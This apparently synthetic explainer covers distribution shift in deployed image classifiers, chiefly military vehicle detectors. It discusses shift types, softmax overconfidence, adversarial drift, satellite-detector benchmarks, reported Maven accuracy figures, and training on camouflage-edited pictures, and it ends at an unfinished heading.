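# Distribution shift in deployed classifiers: how adversaries who change tactics degrade models trained on fixed categories

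## What can change after a classifier is deployed

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one category from a fixed list. An object detector finds objects in a picture, draws a box around each one and assigns it a category. Suppose an army trains a detector on satellite and drone pictures with the categories "tank", "truck" and "aircraft". Annotators draw the boxes and add the labels in several thousand pictures, all taken in one region during one summer. Training adjusts the model until its boxes and labels mostly match theirs. After the army deploys the detector, snow falls, the front moves, and the enemy buys new equipment and hides the old.

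Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), even the very large general-purpose models behind chatbots occasionally make unacceptable errors when the data shift. The label schema, which some authors call the ontology or taxonomy, is the fixed list of categories and their definitions.

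In the usual notation x is the input, here a patch of a picture, and y is its correct label. The training examples are samples from a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives how often each pairing of picture and label turns up. From those samples the classifier builds an estimate of p(y|x), the probability of each label once the picture is given. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define shift as any case in which the joint distribution differs between training and use. That distribution splits into two factors in two equivalent ways:

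p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The left-hand reading starts with a picture, which has some probability of showing a tank, while the right-hand reading starts with a vehicle of some category, which then produces a picture. The main kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

### Four changes to one detector

**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while p(y|x) stays the same. (A covariate is an input variable.) For example, a tank classifier trained on summer pictures will receive different inputs in winter, but a tank with snow on it is still a tank. Performance can still fall because the model only approximates p(y|x), and does so best where it had training examples. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the standard correction, which is to retrain with each old example weighted by p_new(x)/p_old(x), so that the few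 snowy pictures in the collection count for more. This requires new pictures but no new labels. It fails if the summer collection has no snowy pictures, because the ratio is then infinite and there are no examples to weight.

**Label shift** is a change in p(y), the frequency of each category, while p(x|y), how each category looks, stays the same. This happens when the army moves the detector from a tank training ground to a supply route. Suppose a blurred vehicle's appearance is twice as probable for a tank as for a truck. If the training set held equal numbers of both, the chance that it is a tank is 2/3. On a road with nine trucks to every tank, the odds become 2 × 1 to 1 × 9, and the chance drops to 2/11, or 18%, so the right label is now "truck". González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, stress that a change in p(y) also changes p(y|x). Correcting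 for label shift takes less work than correcting for the other kinds. An analyst multiplies each output by the ratio of the new to the old frequency of its category, then rescales the outputs to total 100%. The analyst can even estimate the new frequencies from the detector's predictions on unlabelled pictures, given its known error rates, as long as the pictures contain only categories from the old schema.

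**Concept drift** is a change in p(y|x), the probability of a label given an input. For example, annotators might label every airframe "aircraft", including stripped hulks, before headquarters decides that only airworthy machines count. The same picture of a hulk now has a different correct label. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls this perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, since p(y|x) is what a classifier tries to estimate. Unlabelled pictures may not reveal the change, because the inputs can look the same as before, so someone has to supply new labels.

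**Novel classes** can appear after deployment. For example, a classifier trained to label tanks, trucks and aircraft may encounter a hovercraft, which fits none of its categories. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls this semantic shift and defines it as the appearance of test labels outside the set of training labels. Reweighting the old data cannot help, because they contain no hovercraft.

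Papers define these terms differently. Žliobaitė, Pechenizkiy and Gama, in *An overview of concept drift applications*, use "concept drift" for any unexpected change in the data over time, and security papers often do the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the arrival of a new class as an example of label shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "covariate shift" only where the inputs cause the label. A vehicle causes its picture, so under their rule the snow would count as concept shift, a change in p(x|y). Later definitions, such as the one in *Drift Happens* (2026), drop that condition.

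Camouflage can cause different kinds of shift. If a crew throws a net over a tank and the result looks like nothing in the training set, the change behaves like covariate shift, because the picture is new but "tank" is still the right label. If the crew builds a canvas body over the hull so that it looks like a truck, a picture that used to mean "truck" now sometimes means "tank", so p(y|x) has changed. Both cases fit what *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls "manifestation shift", in which a disease starts to show itself differently in the body. The paper warns that nobody can correct for this shift without strong assumptions about what the differences are. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) finds that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift, so an engineer who picks a correction has to assume a cause.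 In practice, as *Drift Happens* notes, the different kinds of shift seldom occur separately.

### Why the detector calls a hovercraft a truck

The last layer of a typical classifier produces one raw score z for each category. A function called softmax turns the scores into percentages:

confidence in category i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_tank) + exp(z_truck) + exp(z_aircraft)]

The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the three results always add to 100%. A clear picture of a tank might get scores of 8, 3 and 1, which softmax converts to 99.2% tank, 0.7% truck and 0.1% aircraft. The hovercraft doesn't match any category well, and its scores are 0.5 for tank, 2 for truck and −1 for aircraft. Softmax converts these to 17.5% tank, 78.6% truck and 3.9% aircraft, and the operator's screen shows "truck, 79%".

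The operator wants to know whether the object is a truck, but the figure gives the probability of a truck only on the assumption that the object belongs to one of the three categories. The percentages depend only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 10 from every score leaves them unchanged, even though the evidence for every category is now much weaker. With three categories, the highest percentage is always at least 33.3%. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) describes the result as a forced choice, in which the network often gives an unknown object a known label with high confidence.

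Many detectors have an extra output for "background", meaning nothing of interest. This output helps with the rocks and sheds that annotators marked as background in training, but developers can't train it on objects they didn't anticipate. It also adds a second kind of failure, because the detector may classify the hovercraft as background and not report it.

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, measured how often each failure happens. They tested a version of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, trained on the 20 everyday categories of the Pascal VOC photo collection, on objects outside those categories. They also added a filter that marked a detection as unknown if its softmax confidence fell below a threshold set so that 95% of known objects would pass. When the unknown objects resembled known ones (for example, a fox or a zebra, when the categories include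 dog and horse), the detector gave 33.5% a known label, the filter flagged 10.2%, and the remaining 56% or so got no usable box. When the objects were less similar, the wrong labels fell to 15.2%, but the flagged share also fell, to 5.2%, and the detector missed about 80%.

Better filters exist, and the best one on this detector flagged 26.1% of the similar-looking unknowns. About 60% still had no box, because a filter can only check boxes the detector has already drawn. These results come from everyday photographs, and the proportions may differ in overhead imagery. Still, the unknown objects that the detector confidently labels "truck" are probably a smaller part of the problem than the ones it misses.

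### What an adversary adds

Snow changes how both tanks and trucks look, and it would fall whether or not the detector existed. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) identifies three features that distinguish adversarial drift from this kind of change. First, only the malicious class changes. For example, the tanks are covered with nets while the farmers' trucks look the same as before. Second, the change depends on the classifier in use, because the adversary studies it before trying to evade it. Third, the change targets the classifier's errors, so the adversary drops any disguise that doesn't fool it. Moreno-Torres and colleagues add that an adversary can cause any type of shift, so a defence built for one type in the taxonomy isn't guaranteed to face that type.

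A classifier can degrade even when the people it classifies have no malicious intent. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and trainers with default. Once the lender starts using footwear to decide who gets a loan, all applicants wear Oxfords without becoming more creditworthy, so footwear no longer predicts repayment.

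An adversary also chooses when to change tactics. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) divide the defender's problem into two parts: the effort an attacker needs to degrade the model, and the delay before the defender notices and retrains. The attacker benefits during this delay, which is longest where true labels arrive late. For a detector of military vehicles, the true label may not be known until someone walks up to the vehicle. An attacker therefore has reason to save a new disguise for the week of an offensive.

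The defender then repairs the model, and the adversary responds to the repair. In an example adapted from a toy case by Sethi and colleagues, a detector labels a vehicle a truck if it finds at least one of two cues, a canvas roof or the absence of track marks. Trucks in the training set have both cues and tanks have neither. A tank crew can stretch canvas over the turret, sweep away the tracks, or do both, and any of these fools the detector. If the crew does only one, the army can find the tanks again by retraining the detector on the other cue. If the crew does both, the tanks match the trucks on every cue the detector has, and no retraining on those cues will separate them. Security researchers call this data nullification, and the army then needs a different sensor and a new set of labelled pictures. A crew choosing at random among the three options will do both one time in three, while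 a crew that has worked out which cues matter can do both deliberately.

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model that is hardest to fool may also be the hardest to repair. If a model accepts an input as harmless only when all of ten yes-or-no cues are right, a random attempt gets past it once in 1,024 tries, but the attempt that succeeds is a perfect copy of a harmless input. A model that checks only one of those cues lets through half of all random attempts, but only one in 512 of those is a perfect copy, so the defender can usually recover.

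None of this requires adversarial examples, the kind of attack that dominates research on fooling neural networks. The term usually means an input that an attacker has altered very slightly so that a particular model misclassifies it. The attacker typically computes a gradient, which measures how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed a little, and adjusts the pixels accordingly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguish these small changes to a correctly handled input from inputs that an attacker makes without starting from a particular original. They also complain that papers on defences had mostly studied toy games unrelated to any specific security concern.

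Evidence from network intrusion detection, where classifiers look for break-ins in computer traffic, supports the complaint. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites Apruzzese and co-workers, who collaborated with industry and concluded that "real attackers don't compute gradients". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker computing gradients to evade intrusion detection, and calls simple changes made without any knowledge of the model the most practical attack.

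The case looks stronger still for the tank crew. The crew cannot alter the pixels of a picture that the opposing army holds, but a net is cheap and works against human analysts too. It also keeps working when the detector is updated, at least until that army has collected and labelled enough pictures of netted tanks. This fits poorly with the second of Sethi and Kantardzic's marks, because a crew that hides from every observer at once produces a shift meant to cause errors in general, without studying the deployed model.

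### What a random test split hides

Developers usually shuffle their labelled pictures, train on perhaps four fifths and test on the rest. Both parts then follow the same p(x, y), so the test measures how well the detector would do if nothing changed. Neither part contains snow, and both have similar proportions of tanks and trucks. The same annotators applied the same definitions throughout, and they left any hovercraft in the background unlabelled. A tank that stood in one field for a month can appear in both parts, so the detector can score well on those pictures by memorizing them. The pictures also don't reflect any enemy response to the detector, because it is not yet in use.

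*Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on pictures from a game engine. The detector did very well on test pictures from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture. Training on older pictures and testing on newer ones reveals part of the problem, but it cannot show how an adversary will respond to a particular detector. Žliobaitė and colleagues warn that when a system adapts after deployment, its adaptations bias the data it collects. If analysts check only the places where a tank detector raised an alarm, the tanks it missed never reach the next training set.

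The choice of score can hide a shift as well. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which stays low if either is low. Some invented figures for the "tank" category show how differently they react:

| Situation | Tanks present | Tanks found | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
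|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out summer pictures | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Snow | 100 | 40 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Tanks ten times rarer | 10 | 8 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

In the snow, four out of five alarms are still correct, so an operator who sees only the alarms would notice nothing wrong. On the quiet front, the detector still detects tanks as well as before, but most of its alarms are false.

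Mean average precision (mAP) is the usual summary of a detector's performance. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold falls, computed for each category and then averaged over the categories. A detection normally counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true one sufficiently, often by at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. Because the average includes only categories in the label schema, and hovercraft is not one of them, a detector can miss every hovercraft on the river without lowering its mAP.

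## Satellite detectors tested on new places, sensors and weather

A detector can lose much of its accuracy even when nobody is trying to fool it, so any estimate of how much further camouflage lowers accuracy has to use that loss as its baseline. Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*, trained about 100 detectors and tested them on places and disasters that their training pictures didn't cover. Their benchmark, RWDS, has three datasets. Each is divided into domains, which are groups of pictures that share a climate, a country or a storm.

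The climate dataset comes from xView, a public collection of satellite pictures with a resolution of 0.3 metres per pixel. The researchers sorted the pictures into tropical, dry and temperate zones. They kept the 16 of xView's 60 categories that had enough examples in all three zones. The other two datasets show buildings after disasters, and the detector must draw a box around each building and label it damaged or undamaged. One covers floods in India and the United States, and the other Hurricanes Florence, Michael, Harvey and Matthew.

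The team tested six detectors. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN are older designs, and TOOD and DINO are more recent. Grounding DINO and GLIP combine an image network with a language model and build on large general-purpose models. All six ran on their default settings, because an organisation that deploys a detector often can't tune it for each new place.

### The test pictures stay the same and the training changes

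RWDS uses a strict version of mAP that averages the score over ten overlap requirements, from 50% to 95%, so a box in roughly the right place gets only partial credit. Scores run from 0 to 100, and most here are low.

For each domain, the researchers compared a detector trained on that domain with detectors trained elsewhere, using the same test pictures for both because some places are harder than others. GLIP trained on American floods scored 30.7 on American pictures, while GLIP trained on Indian floods scored 11.9 on the same pictures. Comparing the Indian-trained detector's scores across the two countries would have missed this drop, because it scored only 6.7 on new Indian pictures.

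The table gives results for the oldest detector and for one of the two strongest. "Another domain" is the average over detectors each trained on one other domain. "All other domains" is a single detector trained on every domain except the test domain. The last column, from the supplement to *Benchmarking Object Detectors*, gives upper-bound results from detectors trained on every domain, including the test domain.

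| Test pictures | Faster R-CNN, same domain | Faster R-CNN, another domain | Grounding DINO, same domain | Grounding DINO, another domain | Grounding DINO, all other domains | Grounding DINO, all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical | 7.2 | 3.9 | 12.9 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 13.5 |
| Dry | 7.5 | 6.0 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 13.8 |
| Temperate | 7.7 | 3.4 | 13.1 | 7.1 | 9.3 | 12.9 |
| Floods, India | 4.5 | 1.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | – | 6.9 |
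| Floods, US | 25.5 | 1.8 | 31.3 | 10.8 | – | 31.2 |
| Florence | 34.5 | 8.6 | 39.3 | 17.4 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Michael | 18.6 | 6.5 | 24.2 | 9.3 | 12.8 | 24.7 |
| Harvey | 25.1 | 3.7 | 31.0 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 32.2 |
| Matthew | 1.5 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

All six detectors did worse on every test set when trained on a different domain. They lost 7% to 56% of their same-domain score across climate zones, 53% to 86% across hurricanes, and 51% to 93% across floods.

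The 7% loss for Grounding DINO and GLIP on dry-zone pictures understates the effect of moving to a new zone, because the detectors trained in other zones had almost three times as many labelled examples as the local one. The dry training set contains about 43,000 labelled objects, while the tropical and temperate sets contain 117,000 and 125,000. Training on all three zones raised Grounding DINO's dry-zone score to 13.8, and the detectors trained in other zones scored 28% below that.

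In most other rows, the upper-bound score is close to the same-domain score. One detector can evidently handle all the domains if it is trained on pictures from all of them, so the losses come more from missing data than from limits on what the model can learn.

Adding variety to the training data helps, but the amount varies. Training on the three other hurricanes together closed about half the gap on Florence and very little of it on Harvey. Pooling the hurricanes also made the training set larger, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from variety and how much from quantity. An army with images from three fronts likewise can't know in advance how much training on all of them will help on a fourth.

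Al-Emadi and colleagues describe the change between their domains as covariate shift, but in the hurricane data the frequency of the categories changes too. About 21% of the buildings in the Florence training set are damaged, compared with 82% in the Matthew set. Some of the performance loss may therefore come from label shift, which is easier to correct. The Matthew results are weak evidence, since even detectors trained on Matthew scored below 4. The researchers suspect that wrong labels and too few examples of one category caused the low scores.

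They also sorted the errors of three detectors trained on pictures of tropical regions and tested on pictures of dry ones. Most of the drop in performance came from putting objects in the wrong category. The next largest source was drawing boxes around empty background for Grounding DINO and GLIP, and missing objects for Faster R-CNN. In the *FindMeIfYouCan* experiment, most objects from unknown categories got no usable box. The two experiments used different pictures, but they suggest that detectors are more likely to mislabel a familiar kind of object, such as a truck, in an unfamiliar landscape, and more likely to miss an object from an unknown category, such as a hovercraft.

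### The same task in later years

WILDS, a 2021 collection of benchmarks by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, is the usual starting point for tests by year. Its satellite part, FMoW, asks a classifier to assign each picture to one of 62 categories of building or land use. Classifiers trained on pictures from before 2013 got 59.7% of unseen pictures from those years right, and 53.0% of pictures from 2016 onwards. The lowest accuracy for any region fell much further, from 58.3% in the earlier period to 32.3%, in Africa, in the later one.

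The RWDS hurricanes also come from different years, which allows a rough check on whether the age of the training pictures alone explains the drop in scores. Florence and Michael struck a few weeks apart in 2018, and Harvey struck in 2017. Grounding DINO scored 18.2 on Florence after training on Michael and 23.7 after training on the older Harvey pictures, so for these storms the content of the training pictures mattered more than their date.

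### The Air Force recogniser that was 90% confident

Armed forces publish much less about their detectors. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The news site Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well on data from its first sensor, which viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. Simpson put its accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent" on data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above.

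The 90% was the program's own confidence. Simpson said it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time" and gave no measured accuracy for the original sensor. The account therefore shows a gap between confidence and accuracy on the new data, but it doesn't show that accuracy fell from 90% to 25%. If the confidence had been reliable, about 90 of every 100 answers would have been right, but only about 25 were. A rule that sends only low-confidence answers to a human analyst would have missed most of these errors.

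Simpson blamed the training data, as did Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot cited in the article. According to Cummings, a program becomes brittle when most of its training pictures come from one vantage point. Carmakers can fix this by filming more pedestrians, but the Air Force can't easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side.

The test can't show how much the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles each contributed to the result, because all three changed together. Simpson also didn't say how many pictures the test used or what counted as a correct answer. Later retellings have made the result sound firmer than it was. Air Force Times, for example, wrote in March 2026 that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson had described a test of an experimental system.

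### Maven's 60%, and where it comes from

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software for finding objects in drone video. Its image models now feed the Maven Smart System, a map-based program built by Palantir that officers use to select targets and order strikes. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

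Reports put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, and under 30% in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. Air Force Times printed these figures in the present tense in 2026, but credited them to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report by Katrina Manson. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of her reporting, specifies that the 84% figure is for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army unit that used Maven in live-fire exercises.

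Detection scores in Ukraine in 2022 fell to between 10% and 30%, but they don't measure the effect of snow alone, though people often connect the lowest figure with it. Snow, new vehicles and battle damage all appeared in the same weeks. Manson told The Wire China that the models failed to recognise objects in snow and couldn't tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret. Air Force Times gives bad weather and poor visibility as examples of the conditions behind the lowest figure. Manson also said that models that worked in the desert fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green.

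It is also unclear what the 60% measures. If it is recall, it leaves out false alarms, which may have been the bigger problem. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it went into use in Ukraine. Suppose an area of 100 square kilometres contains 50 tanks. At 60% recall, the system would find 30 of them and make 1,000 false detections, so its precision would be about 3%.

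The comparison with humans is unreliable too. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also objected to the comparison itself, since software can search far more ground than any analyst and leave people to check what it finds. A system with 60% recall over a whole province may be more useful than an analyst with 84% recall over one valley, if someone has time to check the alarms.

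Retraining brought the Ukrainian scores back up. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how the Americans gathered new satellite pictures, including some of the long column of tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had contractors retrain the models overnight. The whole recovery took longer. The invasion began in February, and Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that Maven's detections began flowing regularly to the Ukrainians in May. Labelling also takes time, because a single model might need 10,000 accurately labelled pictures, according to *Point, click, destroy*.

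No public figure has replaced the 60%. CSIS writes that the system's performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but the assessment it cites is about staffing. It found that about 20 people matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced Maven's image models, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an undated page, that Maven's accuracy can "meet or exceed" human performance, but the page gives no test results. The Department of War inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* (2026) is classified. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate, but a strike can go wrong for many reasons other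 than a detector's error.

Manson reports that the programme has collected pictures of Chinese ships since 2023 and has shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that recognises a Chinese destroyer. She says the newer models are still less accurate than anyone would want, and that on a boat with only one camera, a drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking.

In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, is more confident, calling the technology mature and blaming institutions for its slow adoption. But some of the institutional barriers Pierson lists would also prevent a recovery like the Ukrainian one. Secrecy rules keep developers from seeing the images they need for retraining, and approval procedures freeze a model at the version that passed, which can be out of date by the time it is needed. Pierson also warns that models trained on static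 datasets "risk rapid obsolescence", especially where a strike depends on telling a T-72 tank from a T-90.

### Ground, angle and shadow

Shortcut learning probably causes many of these failures. Training reinforces any cue that lowers the error on the training pictures, even one unrelated to the object. If nearly every tank in the collection is a dark shape on pale sand, contrast with the ground predicts "tank" about as well as a turret does, and a network can learn it more easily. The cue fails in a jungle, where the ground is as dark as the tank, and can fail in snow, where both may be white. A random test split won't expose the shortcut, because the test pictures have sand in them too.

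Overhead pictures encourage shortcuts because they contain so little of each object. At 0.3 metres per pixel, a tank hull 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers about 23 by 12 pixels. Its shadow may cover more. On flat ground,

shadow length = height of the object / tan(elevation of the sun)

A tank 2.4 metres high casts a shadow of 1.4 metres, or about 5 pixels, under a summer sun at 60°. Under a winter sun at 15°, the shadow is 9 metres, or 30 pixels, which is longer than the tank. Under thick cloud, the tank casts no distinct shadow. If a detector has learned the combined outline of a tank and its shadow in summer, that outline will be different in winter, even without snow.

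The viewing angle determines which parts of an object are visible. An oblique picture of a missile launcher shows its side, with the wheels and supports, while a picture from directly above shows only the top. Training a program on oblique pictures does not teach it what the top looks like. If every training picture contained exactly one missile, the program may also have learned to report one missile per picture.

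The military accounts fit this explanation but don't prove it. The Philippines differed from Afghanistan in its vehicles as well as its vegetation, and the RWDS climate zones differ in their buildings and land cover. To isolate the effect of the ground, an experimenter would have to place the same vehicle on sand, grass and snow and compare the scores.

### Why snow is a poor stand-in for an enemy

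RWDS reports average scores, but an adversary keeps only the disguises that work. Grounding DINO's score of 7.7 on Hurricane Harvey, for example, is the average for three detectors, which scored 10.2, 8.1 and 4.9. If these were one detector's scores against three disguises, the adversary would keep using the third, so the relevant score would be 4.9.

Analysts can also see snow in every picture, so they know that a detector trained in summer may be unreliable. Nets over forty tanks are harder to notice because they change only a tiny part of a province.

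To make the climate zones comparable, the researchers removed every category that didn't appear in all of them. The climate test therefore can't measure how a detector handles new equipment that fits none of the categories it was trained on.

The upper-bound runs assume that someone can collect and label images from the new domain, and that the domain then stays the same. Both conditions nearly held for the recovery in Ukraine, because Russian tanks stood in long columns on an open road. Neither would hold against an opponent who hides and keeps changing disguises.

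Camouflage may harm a detector's performance less than a change of climate does, because a net may hide less of a tank than a jungle does. The RWDS losses therefore set neither a minimum nor a maximum for the damage an opponent can do. In the March 2026 article on the Air Force Times site, Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because "they are all still camouflaged". That is a manufacturer's impression, and measuring the effect would require pictures of the same vehicles with and without their nets.

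## Vehicle detectors tested on camouflaged vehicles

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO and Radboud University compared a detector's results on military vehicles with and without camouflage. They trained the detector on vehicles without camouflage, then tested it on real photographs of vehicles under branches, nets and special coverings.

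The detector was a version of Grounding DINO, one of the two strongest models in the satellite benchmark. The team trained it on 360 photographs, 24 for each of 15 classes of military vehicle. For the test, they could find camouflaged photographs on the web for only seven of the classes: the Leopard 2, M1A2 and T-90 tanks, the CV90 infantry fighting vehicle, the PzH 2000 and M109 self-propelled guns, and the Fennek, a wheeled scout car. Of the 303 test photographs, 93 show foliage, 141 show netting and 69 show multi-spectral camouflage, a covering meant to hide vehicles from other sensors, such as heat cameras, as well as from the eye. Because the test used ordinary photographs, it measures only the covering's effect on a vehicle's visible appearance.

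The researchers scored the detector with the same strict mAP that the satellite benchmark uses. It scored 86.6 on 190 uncamouflaged pictures of the seven classes and 56.8 on the camouflaged pictures. This loss of about a third is well within the range that a change of climate zone caused in satellite pictures, where no opponent was involved. Foliage lowered the score most, to 54.1, followed by netting at 60.4 and multi-spectral camouflage at 75.4.

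Stein and colleagues attribute the order to shape. Branches and nets break up a vehicle's outline and cover its edges, while a multi-spectral covering changes the surface and leaves the outline mostly intact. A second reason may be that the multi-spectral pictures show only four of the classes, one of which, the Fennek, looks little like the tracked vehicles. Scores for each class would show how much this matters, but the paper gives only averages.

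### Correct boxes with wrong labels

The test photographs are mostly close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles remain clearly visible under their camouflage. Stein and colleagues therefore argue that the detector's main difficulty is recognition (deciding which vehicle it is) rather than localisation (finding where it is). Vehicles in six of the seven classes have a barrel, a turret, a hull and tracks. The detector needs finer details, such as the shape of the turret, to tell a Leopard 2 from an M1A2, and a few branches can cover those details without hiding the tank.

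The score also penalises this kind of error twice. If the detector draws a perfect box around a Leopard 2 but labels it "M1A2", the result counts as both a missed Leopard 2 and a false alarm for the M1A2.

The paper does not report separate scores for localisation and recognition, so the argument rests on what the pictures look like. Relabelling all 15 classes as "vehicle" and scoring the same boxes again would test it. If the researchers are right, most of the 30-point loss should disappear. Their view fits the satellite benchmark, where wrong categories also caused most of the drop in a new climate zone.

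These results don't show how a detector would handle camouflage in satellite images. A tank seen from orbit has few fine details for camouflage to obscure, and a net may hide it altogether, so localisation may well be harder than classification.

In *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) photographed five kinds of camouflaged vehicle from a drone. A metal tank covered about 0.024% of one camera's picture, or roughly 34 by 34 pixels out of five million. The team trained a separate detector for each of three sensors, and the training pictures included the same disguises. Even so, the detectors found only 52% to 62% of the vehicles, although 87% to 92% of their detections were correct. Wrong labels would have lowered the second figure too, so the detectors probably drew no box at all around most of the vehicles they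 missed. However, labelling was also easier than in the Dutch test because there were only five categories.

### Adding synthetic camouflage to the training pictures

Reweighting can't repair the Dutch detector, because its training set contained no pictures of camouflaged vehicles. Stein and colleagues made some with an image-editing model, a program that changes a photograph according to a written instruction. They proceeded as follows:

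1. They wrote an instruction for each type of camouflage, asking the editor to add it without changing the vehicle's shape or the background.
2. The editor produced 1,080 camouflaged pictures, three for every original.
3. Each new picture kept the class label of its original. A pre-trained detector drew the boxes again, and people corrected its mistakes.
4. The researchers mixed the edited pictures with the real ones. In the mixture that worked best, a quarter of the pictures were synthetic, and each real picture appeared nine times to make up the rest.
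5. They trained the detector on the mixture and tested it on the real camouflaged vehicles.

They tried two image editors with downloadable weights, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2 Dev. For comparison, they also covered parts of the original pictures with parallel black bars. The bars hide as much of a picture as camouflage might but don't resemble it, so the comparison shows how much of any gain comes just from training on partly hidden vehicles.

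| Training pictures | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| 25% with black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| 25% edited by Flux | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| 25% edited by Qwen | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| 25% edited by fine-tuned Qwen | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
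| 50% edited by fine-tuned Qwen | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

Qwen's pictures raised the score by 20.1 points on foliage and 14.4 on netting, with no loss on uncamouflaged vehicles. Across all the camouflaged pictures, they raised it by 13.1 points, which closed a little under half of the gap. The black bars alone raised it by 5.8 points. Realistic leaves mattered a great deal for foliage, where the bars added only 4.5 points, but for netting the bars produced more than half of the improvement that Qwen's pictures did.

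Both editors made the detector worse on multi-spectral camouflage. The researchers suspect that the editors' own training data included plenty of nets and branches but very little of this specialised military covering. They therefore fine-tuned Qwen, which normally requires pictures of the same vehicle before and after someone camouflages it. No such pairs were available, so they had Qwen remove the camouflage from real photographs and used the results as the "before" pictures. Fine-tuning on fourteen pairs raised the multi-spectral score 4.4 points above the original detector's, but only when half of the detector's training pictures were synthetic. With that mixture, the foliage score was more than 11 points lower than with unmodified Qwen.

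Luck probably accounts for some of these gains. Each score is an average of three training runs, and the foliage test has only about 13 pictures per class. About a tenth of the edited pictures had obvious faults, such as a missing gun barrel. When the researchers removed these from the training set, the foliage score fell from 74.2 to 67.9, although cleaner pictures should not have lowered it. The multi-spectral result is the weakest. The researchers tried 32 combinations of method and mixture on that camouflage, and only six beat the original detector. The 4.4-point gain is from the best of the six, and the second best used black bars.

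Too many synthetic pictures created a new problem. A detector trained only on Flux's pictures scored 28.4 on uncamouflaged vehicles. According to Stein and colleagues, it had learned to rely on traces left by the editing, which real photographs don't contain. This is another case of shortcut learning, this time caused by the synthetic pictures that were meant to improve the detector.

The method's advantage against an opponent is speed. If the editor can already depict a disguise, a written description is enough, and nobody has to photograph the enemy's vehicles first. An unfamiliar covering takes a little longer, but 14 photographs is still far fewer than the 10,000 labelled pictures that a single Maven model might need. The defender still has to notice the disguise first.

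### Camouflage optimised against a detector

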